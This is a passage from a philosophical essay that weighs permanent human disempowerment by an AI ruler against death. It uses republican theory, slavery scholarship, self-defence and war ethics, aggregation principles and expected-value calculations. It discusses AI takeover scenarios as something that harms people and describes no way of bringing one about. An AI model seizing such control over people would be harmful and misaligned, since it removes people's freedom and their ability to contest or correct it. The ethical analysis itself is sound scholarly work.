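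The wrong that subjection adds does not depend on distress, because someone can be under another's power without knowing it. Pettit thinks a person who found out afterwards would recognise that he had been in a bad position.

The philosopher Niko Kolodny, whom Pettit is answering, thinks the deeper complaint is about being ranked below another person in a social hierarchy. In his view, such a hierarchy can exist only between natural persons, and only if it shows in how they act or feel towards each other. He thinks it is a kind of category mistake to rank an individual below a collective body. The same reasoning seems to apply to machines, so a person ruled by an AI would have no complaint of inferiority. Kolodny accepts, however, that subjection to an alien power may also be objectionable. Pettit counts as an agent any system that reliably pursues goals, guided by its representations of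 its surroundings, and adds that a dominating agent must be aware of its power. An AI ruler could meet both conditions.

### How bad being ruled would have to be

Suppose a free year is worth 1 unit, and a year under the ruler contains everything a free year does but is worse by *d* because the person is ruled. Over fifty years, benign control would then lose the person 50*d*, compared with the 50 units they would lose by dying. Control is worse than death only if *d* is greater than 1, which means that being ruled is by itself bad enough to outweigh the value of everything else in the year.

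A time trade-off like those used for illness can roughly estimate *d*. If the man thinks 45 years in a free city would be as good as 50 under the ruler, *d* is 0.1. If he says 25 years, *d* is 0.5 and his loss is 25 units. He has a serious complaint in either case, but he would rank benign control below death only if he preferred dying today to living 50 happy years under a ruler who never troubles him.

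Few people would say that domination alone makes life worse than death, and history gives a reason to doubt it. Pettit notes that domination can arise between husbands and wives and between employers and employees. For most of history, kings had wide powers over their subjects, and the law gave husbands wide powers over their wives. If domination alone were worse than death, many of these people would have been better off dead, including those who lived happily and came to no harm. Kings and husbands had less complete power than an advanced AI might have, but it is hard to believe that making that power complete would raise *d* from a modest value to above 1.

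Pettit's view doesn't commit him to anything so extreme. A Times Higher Education review of his book *Just Freedom* describes non-domination as a matter of degree and not the only good. Even republicans who are alarmed by AI stop short of preferring death. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, discusses a remark that the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky made in 1970 about computers that had taken control: "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets." Sparrow thinks this would be a disaster even if the machines were kind. He argues that citizens are free under a government only if they can contest its decisions and, in the end, overthrow it, and nobody could overthrow a superintelligence. Yet he allows that there might be circumstances in which people should agree to become its pets.

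A case from Luck's *Freedom, AI and God* (2024) helps explain how Sparrow can hold both views. Nobody should board a plane if the worst possible outcome is a crash that kills everyone and the best is a hijacking that everyone survives after a few traumatic days. Luck uses the case to show how much depends on whether life as a pet would be bad. The case also shows that people can have excellent reason to avoid a fate they would much prefer to death, since every passenger would rather be hijacked than killed.

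Luck's main argument is that Sparrow's objection to a friendly superintelligence applies equally to God. God could interfere in anyone's choices, nobody could overthrow him, and nobody could look him in the eye as an equal. Anyone who hopes that God exists must therefore think that domination by the right sort of agent can be acceptable. Luck compares this with parents, who must be able to overrule their children to care for them properly. He isn't confident that a friendly AI would be the right sort of agent, and the comparison with parents is limited because children grow up. Believers may also think that God's rule involves a loss of freedom that its benefits outweigh. But hardly anyone who hopes that God exists thinks this loss exceeds all the good in their lives.

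Domination could make more difference in servitude, where less good remains to outweigh it. Suppose the 0.4 for a year on the maintenance crew reflects only the work, the dormitory and the travel ban. If being ruled lowers that by another 0.5, the year is worth −0.1, and 50 such years are a loss of 55 units, slightly more than the loss from death. A republican could therefore rank servitude worse than death without saying the same of benign control. But if the 0.4 comes from an objective list, it is already lower because she isn't free, and subtracting *d* would count that twice.

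### Social death

The term "social death", from the study of slavery, may seem to put subjection and death on the same level. In *Slavery and Social Death*, Patterson (1982) compared slaveholding societies from ancient Greece to the American South and defined slavery as "the permanent, violent domination of natally alienated and generally dishonored persons". Natal alienation is the loss of all recognised ties of birth. A slave had no enforceable claims on parents, children or ancestors and belonged to no community in his own right. Patterson called such a person socially dead.

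Patterson uses the phrase to describe a person's standing, not to claim that slavery is as bad as dying. He stresses that slaves had partners, friends and children they loved deeply, but their masters and the law didn't recognise these ties, so a master could break them whenever he liked. Peter Clifton, who had been enslaved in South Carolina, said that men there were always afraid of being sold away from their wives and children. His own master believed in whipping, but Clifton said he had never known him to separate a family. The master's power to do so was enough to make people afraid.

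Natal alienation also casts doubt on the first premise of the inclusion argument. When a free man dies, his children keep his name and inherit his property, and the community still counts him as their father. Slavery took all of this from fathers. Still, an enslaved father who saw his children every evening had more of what makes fatherhood worthwhile than a dead father whose children kept his name.

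The historian Brown (2009) thinks other scholars have relied too heavily on Patterson's idea of social death and overlooked how enslaved people rebuilt social ties. His example is a funeral aboard the slave ship *Hudibras*, where the captives used a death among them to establish who they were to one another. This suggests that they were socially dead only in a formal sense.

Patterson also connects slavery with death more literally. Slavery nearly always began as a substitute for death, usually for a captive whom the victors would otherwise have killed, but also for people facing execution or starvation. He calls it a conditional commutation, because the master suspended the execution only for as long as the slave submitted. The fact that captives were enslaved instead of killed does not show that enslavement was the milder fate. A highwayman who takes a traveller's purse instead of his life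 has done him no favour, and we learn little about how seriously the traveller was wronged from what he hands over at gunpoint. The commutation also left the slave's life in the master's hands. Any ruler who can interfere in every part of a man's life can also end it, so the man by the coast faces a small risk of what the dead have suffered, as well as the loss of his freedom.

One of the texts Patterson quotes does rank slavery below death. In Plato's *Gorgias*, Callicles says that a slave had better die than live, because when others trample on him he can help neither himself nor anyone he cares about. Patterson follows this with the memory of a Mr Reed, interviewed in about 1930, whose sister was tied up and whipped by their master for breaking a clock while the whole family stood by, unable to help her. Such helplessness is a strong reason to fear servitude, but a much weaker reason to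 fear benign control, where nobody is whipped and the law recognises the man's marriage. Callicles' reason applies to this man only because he would be just as helpless if the ruler turned cruel, and a danger that never materialises isn't as bad as having to watch a sister being whipped.

### Kant on life and honour

Immanuel Kant, in his *Lectures on Ethics*, seems to go further than any republican. He says that much in the world is far more important than life, and that "to live is not a necessity; but to live honourably while life lasts is". He thinks a person who can stay alive only by dishonouring his humanity ought to sacrifice his life instead. One of his examples is a woman who can survive only by surrendering her person to another's will.

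Kant is mostly concerned here with what people do to survive, and much less with what others do to them, so he sounds like Patrick Henry only out of context. He thinks a person must prefer death when he would otherwise have to act disgracefully, for example by deserting his comrades. A man whom a ruler subjugates without his consent has done nothing disgraceful. Even the example of the woman depends on describing what happens to her as something she does, and few people would now accept that description or the duty Kant derives from it.

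Kant's discussion of Cato supports this reading. Cato, a Roman statesman, killed himself rather than fall into Caesar's hands. Kant considers this the easiest suicide to defend, but he still condemns it. He says Cato would have acted nobly if he had remained steadfast under whatever torments Caesar inflicted. A person can therefore live honourably even in a tyrant's prison, and Kant forbids suicide under any conditions, including misery. Someone who followed him consistently might have to accept death rather than help a ruler enslave others, but couldn't choose death merely to escape being ruled.

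In discussing religion, Kant describes human beings as God's property and compares a person who commits suicide to a bondman who defies a beneficent master. He evidently saw nothing degrading in being owned by a perfectly good God. He would probably not have said the same of being owned by a machine, but his view of God shows that he did not think an owner's unlimited power by itself made a life dishonourable.

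### Killing someone with a day to live

A claim against subjection may not depend on whether domination makes a life go worse, just as a claim against being killed may not depend on how much life the victim loses. McMahan imagines someone who painlessly kills a man with only a day left to live, which he would have spent lying in bed. The man loses almost nothing, yet the killing seems seriously wrong. McMahan's explanation is that it fails to respect him as an autonomous person.

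If the wrong were proportional to the loss, killing a 30-year-old with 50 good years ahead would be about 18,000 times as serious as killing this man, which hardly anyone believes. The complaint against being killed must therefore have at least two parts, one that grows with the loss and one that comes from the disrespect and stays large even when the loss is tiny.

The complaint against being subjugated plausibly has the same two parts. For the 30-year-old, the losses are 50 units for death and 30 for servitude at 0.4. Suppose that killing and enslaving are equally disrespectful and that the disrespect counts for 200 units in each case. The totals are then 250 and 230, so killing is still the graver wrong, but by a much smaller proportion. Enslavement would be graver only if its disrespect counted for over 20 units more than the disrespect of killing. The figure of 200 is arbitrary, and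 giving disrespect much less weight would widen the proportional gap.

Enslavement arguably shows more disrespect than killing. A murderer may only want his victim out of the way, whereas an enslaver makes his victim act for purposes that aren't her own. Patterson describes the slave as an extension of the master's power, and Kant's best-known principle forbids treating people merely as means. The enslaver also repeats the wrong every day. The opposing argument is that killing is the most complete interference, because it removes every option at once and leaves the victim unable to protest, resist or forgive. This argument applies the inclusion argument to wrongs instead of losses.

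We can adapt McMahan's case to compare subjection with killing. Suppose a woman has one day to live, and a man secretly acquires complete legal power over her for that day. He leaves her in bed, and she never finds out. He has wronged her, but surely much less than if he had killed her. If he instead makes her spend the day sewing his shirts, the wrong is far closer to killing. Because she loses very little in every version, the difference must come mainly from the disrespect. This suggests that servitude might be a wrong comparable to killing, while benign control is a lesser one.

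We can't use the test to determine how the wrong of subjection changes when it lasts for decades. Owning someone for 50 years seems worse than owning her for a day, even if the owner never gives an order, and adding up the days of one life doesn't break the rule against combining different people's complaints. But the disrespect in a killing doesn't seem to grow with the number of days the victim would have had. Anyone who claims that 50 years of benign control is a wrong comparable to killing has to explain why disrespect should accumulate in one case and not in the other.

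Disrespect also needs someone to show it, and nobody shows disrespect when a disease kills someone. So even if enslaving and killing are equally wrong, it doesn't follow that a claim to be freed is as strong as a claim to be cured. If an AI ruler can't grasp that people have moral status, its control may be more like a disease than a crime, and the subjected person's complaint of disrespect would be against whoever built or released it.

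### Whether most people are already powerless

This may seem exaggerated to someone who thinks ordinary people have hardly any power to lose. Andrew Gelman, Nate Silver and Aaron Edlin estimated that an American voter had, on average, about a one in 60 million chance of deciding the 2008 presidential election. Few people have ever influenced a law, and even fewer have influenced the direction of civilization. If a well-meaning AI administration replaced a remote human one, the schoolteacher might notice shorter queues but little other change.

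Kolodny gives a more radical version of this objection to republicanism. If domination requires only that others could interfere with us, then everyone is always dominated, since any large enough group could band together against any one of us. The man by the coast would then be no more unfree than anybody else. Pettit replies that the possibility that a dominating agent will form is different from the power of one that already exists. A customer who walks into a café full of hostile racists is under the group's power if each of them knows that the others would back him up in throwing the customer out. If they don't know this, there is only a danger that the group will gain that power. Pettit's reply preserves the distinction between free people and slaves, but it doesn't show that the schoolteacher had much power before the takeover.

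The deflationary objection is strongest when people lose something remote from their own lives. AI systems might prevent humanity from ever settling other stars but leave societies on Earth to develop in their own way. Humanity's future would be much smaller, and by some definitions this would be permanent disempowerment. But almost nobody alive would have gone to the stars anyway, so a schoolteacher, for example, would have almost no personal claim to the lost opportunity.

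The case changes if the systems shape her own life and culture. They might decide what her pupils learn, which songs and religions spread, and what people come to want. Pettit counts misrepresenting someone's options as interference, so a ruler who manages people's beliefs in this way interferes with them as well as having power over them. Advertisers, broadcasters and governments already do this to some extent, but they compete with one another, and she can ignore most of them, join a dissenting church or teach her own children something else. If a single ruler shaped all of these influences, she would have no independent source to check her beliefs against. She could complain of that on her own behalf, even though her vote had never decided an election.

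## What self-defence and rescue cases imply about the ranking

The schoolteacher may have a genuine complaint against a ruler who shapes everything she hears, but we can't tell from that how her complaint compares with another person's claim to live. Philosophers often make such comparisons by asking what people may do to prevent a harm. If a person may kill an attacker to prevent it, or may save herself from it and let a stranger die, the harm must be serious, though it is harder to tell from these permissions how serious.

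### What people may kill to prevent

Defensive force must be proportionate, which means roughly that the harm it does must fit the harm it prevents. A woman may not kill a man to stop him bruising her leg, even if nothing less would work. Lazar, in *National Defence, Self-Defence, and the Problem of Political Aggression*, uses the common term "vital interests" for interests weighty enough to justify killing to protect them, including those in not being killed, seriously wounded, tortured, raped or kidnapped. The Model Penal Code, a template for American criminal law, similarly allows deadly force in self-defence only against death, serious bodily injury, forcible rape and kidnapping.

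Kidnapping is the most relevant case here because a kidnapper need not injure anyone. If people may kill to avoid captivity, the loss of liberty alone can justify killing to prevent it. That shows the harm is above some threshold, not that it is as bad as death. A woman may kill a kidnapper who would hold her for a month, as well as one who would hold her for life. Even if a month in captivity is worth nothing to her, she loses a twelfth of a unit, compared with 50 if she dies at 30.

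We learn more about the ranking from harms that do not justify defensive killing than from harms that do. If a person may kill an attacker to save her life, but may not kill the same attacker to prevent some other harm, then that harm gives her a weaker claim than death does. The attacker must be the same in both cases because his guilt affects what defenders may do. On the most permissive view that Lazar finds plausible, defenders may discount an attacker's interests in proportion to his culpability, so they might be allowed to kill a fully culpable attacker to protect a less than vital interest. If the person who poses the threat is blameless, like a driver whose brakes have failed, only a vital interest can justify killing him. The comparison is therefore clearest when nobody is to blame.

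### The bloodless invasion

Most people believe a country may fight any invader. The bloodless invasion problem is to explain why it may fight even an invader who wants only political control and will harm nobody who submits. McMahan, in *What Rights May Be Defended by Means of War?*, takes an example from John Steinbeck's wartime novella *The Moon Is Down*. A colonel occupies a town because his country needs the town's coal. He hopes the local people will keep working the mine without trouble, in which case hardly anyone needs to die.

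Lazar uses the problem to attack reductionism, the view that the rules for killing in ordinary life also govern killing in war. His eight premises condense to six:

1. Reductionists can justify killing in war only as self-defence or as a lesser evil.
2. These justifications allow people to kill someone who isn't culpable only to protect vital interests.
3. Nobody can repel an invasion without killing many people who aren't culpable.
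4. Some invaders threaten only purely political interests, meaning people's interests in their own state's control of a territory.
5. Purely political interests are not vital.
6. An acceptable theory must allow people to fight such invaders.

If all six are true, reductionism is false. For personal claims, the important question is whether political interests are vital, and Lazar gives two cases to show that they aren't. Suppose Scotland voted to leave the United Kingdom. The English, Welsh and Northern Irish would lose their state's control of Scotland, but that loss would not be comparable to being killed or kidnapped. Now suppose a woman has an accident outside a man's house, which stops him from driving to the polling station. It seems wrong for him to harm her to clear a path for his car. Lazar thinks it would still be wrong if the same thing happened at every election, if she was never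 at fault.

The Scottish case shows little about disempowerment, because the English would go on governing themselves. The blocked voter is much closer to the schoolteacher. He has permanently lost his vote but kept everything else, and because the woman is blameless, the comparison needs no discount for guilt. If her car were about to run him over, a permissive theory of self-defence would let him kill her. His vote therefore gives him a far weaker claim than his life does. The case's one weakness is that everyone else in his country can still vote. The schoolteacher's neighbours have lost their votes too, so she lives under a ruler nobody can remove, which may be worse for her than being the only person without a vote.

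Lazar is reluctant to give up the belief that countries may fight such invaders. He suggests that the justification may lie in goods that don't reduce to any individual's interests, such as the value of a self-governing community. He rejects the alternative of adding up the citizens' lesser interests, partly because India's extra billion or so people would then justify it in killing more Pakistanis in a territorial war than Pakistan could justify killing Indians. If he is right, the common belief that independence is worth a war is poor evidence of how strong any one citizen's claim is.

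### Rodin and Steinhoff

David Rodin keeps the ordinary rules of self-defence and accepts that they can forbid a defensive war. Steinhoff's *Rodin on Self-Defense and the "Myth" of National Self-Defense* describes Rodin's view as requiring a state to surrender to an invader who credibly promises to spare its people if they submit. Rodin considers lethal force disproportionate in defence of territory, resources, the vote or free expression, though not in defence of life, bodily integrity or freedom from slavery. He adds that a threat to kill anyone who resists is a further reason not to resist, since people would lose their lives defending something less important to them.

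Steinhoff replies that Rodin overlooks much of what an armed threat does to its victim. A mugger with a gun does more than a pickpocket who steals the same dollar, because he also controls what his victim does with her own body. In Steinhoff's words, the mugger "temporarily enslaves" her, and he also attacks her honour and the legal order. The police would not have to step aside if armed robbers came for a man's coin collection and promised not to hurt anyone.

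This is a good reason to think that muggers lose much of their protection against defensive force, but it doesn't help rank slavery against death. If a minute at gunpoint counts as slavery, then slavery can be much less serious than death. Steinhoff's comparison mostly concerns how badly the mugger wrongs his victim, and a victim can be greatly wronged while suffering little harm, such as the loss of a dollar and an unpleasant evening.

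Steinhoff's argument about risk is more useful. People sensibly risk death for things worth much less than life. Road traffic kills about a million people a year, and most people accept it for the sake of mobility. He also imagines an injection that saves an unconscious patient's nose but has a one in 10,000 chance of killing her. If doctors give it to 100,000 patients, about ten will die, yet each patient had good reason to want it. Similarly, a government that goes to war for political freedom does not necessarily neglect the citizens who die.

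The standard example shows how far this goes. At a yearly quality of 0.95, political exclusion costs a 30-year-old 2.5 of her 50 units. If resistance were certain to succeed, she should accept a risk of death of up to 5% to avoid that loss. In a country of 40 million people like her, that could mean two million deaths. People could thus have good reason to fight a terrible war for their votes even though each of them considered losing the vote only a twentieth as bad as dying. (The calculation leaves out everyone they would kill on the other side.)

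### McMahan on lesser aggression

McMahan calls an attack "lesser aggression" if killing and other serious harms are not among its aims. He rejects both the traditional view that states may nearly always go to war against it and the view that they seldom may. One of his examples is the Falklands War of 1982, in which Argentina seized islands with only 1,800 inhabitants. Argentine rule would probably have changed the islanders' daily lives very little, and 650 Argentine combatants died when Britain retook the islands. McMahan thinks killing 650 may have been proportionate, but killing 100,000 would not have been.

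It is surprisingly hard to explain why the number should matter, because a thousand assassins who each intend to kill the same man don't become safe from his self-defence by being numerous. McMahan's answer is that soldiers in a mild invasion share responsibility for a limited harm. Most are also young, misinformed and under pressure to obey, so they are not very culpable. Suppose a soldier's conduct makes him liable to a harm of *x*, and death is a harm of *d*. Killing him then goes beyond his liability by *d* − *x*. If the defenders have to kill *n* soldiers, they must justify the excess,

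*n*(*d* − *x*),

as a lesser evil than letting the invasion succeed. If *d* is 50 and *x* is 20, the excess is 19,500 units for 650 deaths and 3 million units for 100,000. As the invading army grows, each soldier's share of the harm shrinks, so *x* falls and the excess grows even faster.

If each of the 1,800 islanders stood to lose 2.5 units, their combined loss would be only 4,500. Anyone who defends the war on this basis needs further reasons, and McMahan offers some: successful invasions encourage others, a mild invader may become harsh, and soldiers who threaten to kill resisters make themselves liable to more harm. None of these reasons shows that an islander's vote is worth as much as a soldier's life.

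McMahan does not count attacks aimed at the harsher grades of disempowerment as lesser aggression. He holds that people may kill to prevent enslavement, or captivity for a long or indefinite period. He also excludes from that category an indefinite occupation with martial law, curfews and tight restrictions on emigration. The maintenance worker's servitude is therefore clearly above the threshold for defensive killing, and so is torment.

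Benign control is harder to rank. McMahan imagines an intruder who will stay in someone's home indefinitely and dictate how he conducts his affairs. Killing the intruder would plausibly be permissible if nothing else could prevent this. But McMahan warns that a foreign government is usually easier to live with than a stranger giving orders in one's own home. The ruler of the man by the coast has the intruder's power but grants whatever the man asks. The intruder case gives little support to killing to prevent benign control if the householder may kill because of the orders he would otherwise have to obey, but much more if he may kill because of the intruder's power over him. Republicans, who object to domination even when the ruler never interferes, will favour the explanation based on power, but most people would probably be less sure about an intruder who never gave an order.

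### Ukraine and the threat to kill

Lang's *Against the Odds* (2024) defends Ukraine's resistance to the Russian invasion but doesn't claim that political freedom is obviously a vital interest. Lang thinks people may kill to avoid dismemberment, rape or enslavement, but not to keep a wallet. He writes that "it's hard to say" whether they may kill to avoid permanent political subjugation. Losing one vote does not seem to justify killing, but a dictator who abolishes elections takes every future vote from everyone. Lang adds that lasting domination may damage people's self-respect, and that this loss may be grave enough to justify lethal defence.

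Lang also has an argument that doesn't depend on settling this. A mugger who demands £50 threatens his victim's money unconditionally, and threatens her life only if she resists. She is surely allowed to push him away. If she did, he would try to kill her, and she could then kill him to save her life. Since she knows how the fight would go, Lang thinks she may skip these steps and kill him immediately. By the same reasoning, citizens may use lethal force against an invader who threatens to kill them if they resist.

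Lazar thinks arguments of this kind prove too much. If a man meant only to pinch a woman but would answer any resistance with slightly more force, the same reasoning would let her justify each increase in force until she could kill him. Lazar also finds the reasoning circular when an invader will use lethal force only against lethal resistance. The defenders can use his threat to justify lethal resistance only if that resistance is already permissible, which is what they were trying to show. McMahan once found a version of the argument plausible, but he now thinks it would probably be disproportionate to kill a mugger who will leave quietly with ten dollars.

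The ranking of death and subjection doesn't depend on who wins this dispute. If the threat to kill is what justifies lethal defence, the victim is defending her life, as Lang stresses. Permission to shoot the invader then doesn't show that political freedom is as important as life, just as permission to shoot the mugger doesn't show that £50 is. McMahan quotes an argument more relevant to subjection, John Locke's point that a man who would take away my liberty might take everything else once he had me in his power. On this view, part of the claim against subjection is a claim against death, reduced by the chance that the ruler will never kill.

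Lang's advice to political leaders is a better guide to his ranking. He thinks they should not make decisions that will predictably lead to mass slaughter unless they suspect their people would otherwise face enslavement or mass killing. He therefore treats enslavement as comparable to death, though not necessarily as bad, and the loss of political independence as less bad than either.

### Saving oneself or a stranger

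In a rescue, nobody has to be guilty, so no one's claim has to be discounted for guilt. Many people would save a large number of others from being permanently bedridden rather than save one person from death, but would save that person rather than spare any number of others a very minor harm. Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, explains both judgments with a principle called Aggregate Relevant Claims. Under this principle, a rescuer should add up only the claims that are strong enough to be relevant when compared with the strongest claim on the other side.

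In *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize*, Voorhoeve tests whether a weaker claim is strong enough to count against a stranger's life. He asks us to imagine that the weaker claim is ours, and that we care about ourselves as much as morality permits and about the stranger only as much as it requires. If we could then save ourselves and let the stranger die, our claim is relevant. A man may use his own resources to avoid paraplegia even if they could have cured a stranger's fatal illness, although giving them up would be admirable. He may not do the same to avoid a headache. Enough cases of paraplegia can therefore outweigh one death, but no number of headaches can.

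A relevant claim can still be much weaker than a claim against death. If a rescuer can help only one of two people, she should save the one who is dying, not the one facing paraplegia. The dying man may also save himself and leave the other to be paralysed. Voorhoeve's test can therefore show that the weaker claim is strong enough that rescuers may count it, but not that the two claims are equal.

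Suppose a person has enough money to buy her own release from a ruler's power or to pay for an operation that will save a stranger's life, but not both. The maintenance worker may surely buy her release, since very few people would tell her to spend the next 50 years under guard so that a stranger could live. The captive in the cell may too. The schoolteacher would regain only her say in politics, and it seems wrong to let someone die for that, at least if politics was never very important to her.

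The man by the coast is a closer case. If a year in a wheelchair is worth 0.8, a 30-year-old who becomes paraplegic loses 10 units, and Voorhoeve thinks people may protect themselves from that. If the man loses 25 units over his 50 years by being ruled, he should be allowed to protect himself too. If he loses only 5, it is unclear whether he may.

If a rescuer adds up the relevant claims in proportion to these losses, it takes the following number of people to outweigh one death at 30.

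| Fate, with illustrative loss | May a person save herself and let a stranger die? | People needed to outweigh one death |
|---|---|---|
| Political exclusion (2.5) | Probably not | No number is enough (21 if the claims counted) |
| Benign control (5) | Unclear | 11 if the claims count |
| Benign control (25) | Probably | 3 |
| Servitude (30) | Yes | 2 |
| Torment at −0.2 (60) | Yes | 1 |

Voorhoeve also gives more weight to people who would otherwise be worse off, so the exact numbers could change. But if servitude is roughly this bad, a rescuer doesn't have to save a large number of people from it to justify leaving one person to die.

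The first row of the table is much harder to accept, because it implies that a rescuer should save one life even if a million people permanently lose any say in how their society is run. Lang thinks people could justifiably kill a single saboteur to keep their country from permanently losing its democracy. A saboteur is guilty, but many people would also let an innocent person die to prevent that loss. Perhaps Voorhoeve's test is too strict about political exclusion, or perhaps, as Lazar suspects, self-government has a value beyond what each citizen can claim for herself. If the million people were scattered across many countries that all remained democracies, letting someone die to restore their votes would be much less tempting. This suggests that the reluctance to accept the first row comes mostly from the loss of democracy. Some of that loss may still fall on each citizen, because she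 has to live under a ruler whom nobody can vote out.

The principle also makes the weight of a claim depend on which other options are available. Suppose a rescuer can either free 1,000 people from servitude or restore political rights to a million, and that claims against political exclusion are relevant to claims against servitude. She should help the million. If she then discovers that she could save one person from death instead, the million's claims become irrelevant, and she should free the 1,000. Critics such as Alastair Norcross and Derek Parfit find it perverse that an option she won't choose should change her decision.

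Voorhoeve answers with an example about a promise. A woman with a spare room may live alone or generously take in an asylum seeker. If she has promised the room to a friend, she may no longer keep it empty, but she may still give it to the asylum seeker and explain this to her friend. The promise rules out one option even though she may break it. A person facing death might likewise have a claim that rules out helping the million, even though it doesn't require the rescuer to save him. The analogy makes the pattern less strange, but a promise usually gives one person a special claim on another, and the dying person may have no such claim on the rescuer.

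### What people say in surveys

Voorhoeve reports that Korbinian Rueger surveyed 532 people online, mostly philosophy students at the London School of Economics and subscribers to a philosophy mailing list. About 64% said that enough cases of paraplegia could outweigh one death but that no number of headaches could. Another 31% said neither could, and 4% said both could. Voorhoeve acknowledges that people interested in the topic were probably overrepresented.

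In one of three experiments in *Partial Aggregation*, Kneer and Viehoff asked 77 members of the public how a hospital should choose between treating ten patients with appendicitis, who would otherwise die, and treating a larger number with something less serious. When the less serious condition was small cysts that hurt about once a month, 94% said no number of patients could be large enough to take priority over the ten. 68% said the same about a growth that causes constant and often severe headaches. These respondents seem much more reluctant than Rueger's to let serious harms outweigh deaths, although lifelong headaches are not the same as paraplegia. If they felt similarly about servitude, they would save one dying person even if it meant leaving a great many people in servitude.

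Another experiment suggests that a mild but lasting harm can help decide between two equal claims to life. A rescuer could save only one of two people with fatal snakebites, and if she saved one of them, she could also treat that person's husband. When he had a mild headache that would pass in half an hour, 55% of participants said she should flip a coin. When he would otherwise have a mild headache about once a week for the rest of his life, 67% said she should save his wife and treat him. Political exclusion is also lasting, and mild for some people, so a claim against it might decide between two equal claims to life even if it could never outweigh one.

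The last experiment tested the connection Voorhoeve relies on. Kneer and Viehoff asked 138 people whether saving enough severed fingers could matter more than saving one life, and 66% said it could not. They then asked all the participants how much harm they would have to accept to rescue a stranger from a burning building. If Voorhoeve is right, people who think fingers can't outweigh a life should also think they must give up a finger to save a life. But 41% of them said the most they had to sacrifice was something less than a finger. At the other extreme, 24% said they must accept anything short of death, which taken literally would include servitude. Overall, the two sets of answers were not significantly correlated.

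Kneer and Viehoff point out that this doesn't refute Voorhoeve, who is arguing about which moral views are correct, not which ones people hold. Their question also differs from his test. Forcing a way into a burning building means injuring oneself, and people may think they owe a stranger less when helping him would injure them than when they are only choosing which of two existing threats to remove. But Frances Kamm and Victor Tadros have also objected that a person may be permitted to keep her own finger even though rescuers should never weigh fingers against a life. If they are right, the maintenance worker's permission to secure her own freedom doesn't guarantee that a rescuer should count her claim, because that permission may come only from a special right to look after her own life.

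### Does the test assume the ranking?

The test may also be circular. If we allow the maintenance worker to save herself because we already think servitude is nearly as serious as death, then her permission isn't an independent reason to think so. John Halstead made the related objections that the principle looks ad hoc, because its defenders may have adjusted it to give the answers they wanted, and that it assumes the one-to-one comparisons it is supposed to justify. *The Aggregation Problem for Scanlonian Contractualism* (van Gils, 2019) discusses Julius Schönherr's similar objection that the test begs the question.

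Voorhoeve replies that he assumes comparing claims one at a time has some merit. He uses the test to identify which departures from this approach are especially serious, not to justify the approach itself. He also defends the general method of looking for principles that fit both our firm judgments about cases and our other moral beliefs. On this method, a principle can explain a judgment and also gain support from it.

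Kneer and Viehoff found that people's views about self-sacrifice didn't closely match their views about rescue. This helps him, because the two should have matched closely if the first were just the second restated. But it also makes it harder for him to say that one explains the other, at least in respondents' thinking.

The reply works well for servitude, because people who disagree about the theory still agree that a woman may save herself from a lifetime of forced labour. It works less well for benign control, because people have to decide how bad that condition is before they apply the test. Someone who thinks that being at another's mercy is a grave misfortune will say the man by the coast may buy his freedom while a stranger dies, and someone who thinks he has lost almost nothing will say he may not.

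## What permanence adds

Writers who mention disempowerment alongside extinction usually stress that it would be permanent. But death is permanent too, and more reliably so, because people can be wrong that a regime will never fall. Permanence alone therefore can't make disempowerment worse than death. It can only remove an advantage that temporary subjection has over death, that a living person may one day be free.

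"Permanent" can mean four things here. The first is that the harm lasts for more years. The second is that the person has no chance of recovery, however long she waits. The third is that she has lost hope, which is a fact about her state of mind and may not match her actual chances of rescue. The fourth is that nobody will ever right the wrong by restoring what she lost or compensating her for it.

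### A small chance of liberation

Suppose the 30-year-old in the standard example lives under a ruler who makes each year of her life worth −0.2 units, slightly below the neutral level. If nobody can ever remove the ruler, her remaining 50 years are worth −10.

Now suppose that at the start of every year there is a 2% chance that the ruler falls, and that each year after that is worth 1. The chance that she is still subjected in year *k* is 0.98^*k*. Adding up these chances over 50 years gives 31.2 expected years of subjection, which leaves 18.8 expected years of freedom. Her future is then worth

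18.8 − (0.2 × 31.2) = 12.6 units.

Dying now would be worth 0, so permanence turns a fate better than death into one that is worse. Even a small chance of the ruler falling, anything above about 0.7% a year, is enough to reverse this. At 0.7% a year, she has roughly a three in ten chance of seeing the ruler fall in her lifetime.

| Value of each subjected year | Future with no chance of liberation | Future with a 2% chance each year |
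|---|---|---|
| Political exclusion, 0.95 | 47.5 | 48.4 |
| Servitude, 0.4 | 20 | 31.3 |
| Torment, −0.2 | −10 | 12.6 |
| Torment, −1 | −50 | −12.3 |

Permanence changes the ranking only in the third row. Servitude at 0.4 is better than death whether or not it can end. Torment at −1 is worse than death if it is permanent, and also if the chance of liberation is below about 3% a year. With a 2% chance, permanence changes the ranking only if a subjected year is worth between about −0.6 and 0.

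Permanence lowers the value of her future by 22.6 units, from 12.6 to −10, entirely because it replaces 18.8 expected years of freedom with years of subjection that are each 1.2 units worse. Someone who calculates the loss over 50 subjected years and then adds a penalty because the subjection is permanent counts the same harm twice. Any further penalty has to be for something other than the number of years she is subjected.

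Imagine two women who each live for 50 years at −0.2. The first woman's ruler could have fallen at any time but happened to survive, while the second woman's ruler could never have fallen. (If such a ruler had a 2% chance of falling each year, 36% of people would be as unlucky as the first woman.) Both women had equally bad years and lost 60 units. If the second woman has an additional complaint, it must be about having no prospect of freedom, rather than about any effect this had on her life.

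Much longer lives would make permanence matter far more. If medicine gave her 1,400 years, as in Bostrom's model, she would spend only about 49 of them on average under a ruler with a 2% chance of losing power each year. Her future would then be worth about 1,340 units, compared with −280 under a ruler who could never lose power.

### Option value

Economists have a separate argument for being careful about anything irreversible, which Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher published in 1974 and Claude Henry published independently that same year. The OECD's *Cost‑Benefit Analysis and the Environment* explains it with a forest that a government could preserve or turn into farmland. The government knows roughly what the crops will be worth, but not whether the forest contains something valuable, such as a useful species. Clearing the forest can't be undone, but if the government waits, it can find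 out more before choosing. Option value is what the government gains by keeping that choice open.

Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, analyzed a partly hypothetical case involving a wild relative of maize from the mountains of Mexico. They assumed expected future benefits of $3.1 billion from developing the land and less than $0.8 billion from preserving it. But preservation might lead to a far better crop, and the chance to find out before deciding was worth $328 million. The government should therefore develop the land immediately only if doing so brings at least that much extra benefit in the first period. This value comes from being able to choose better with more information, so it doesn't depend on disliking risk.

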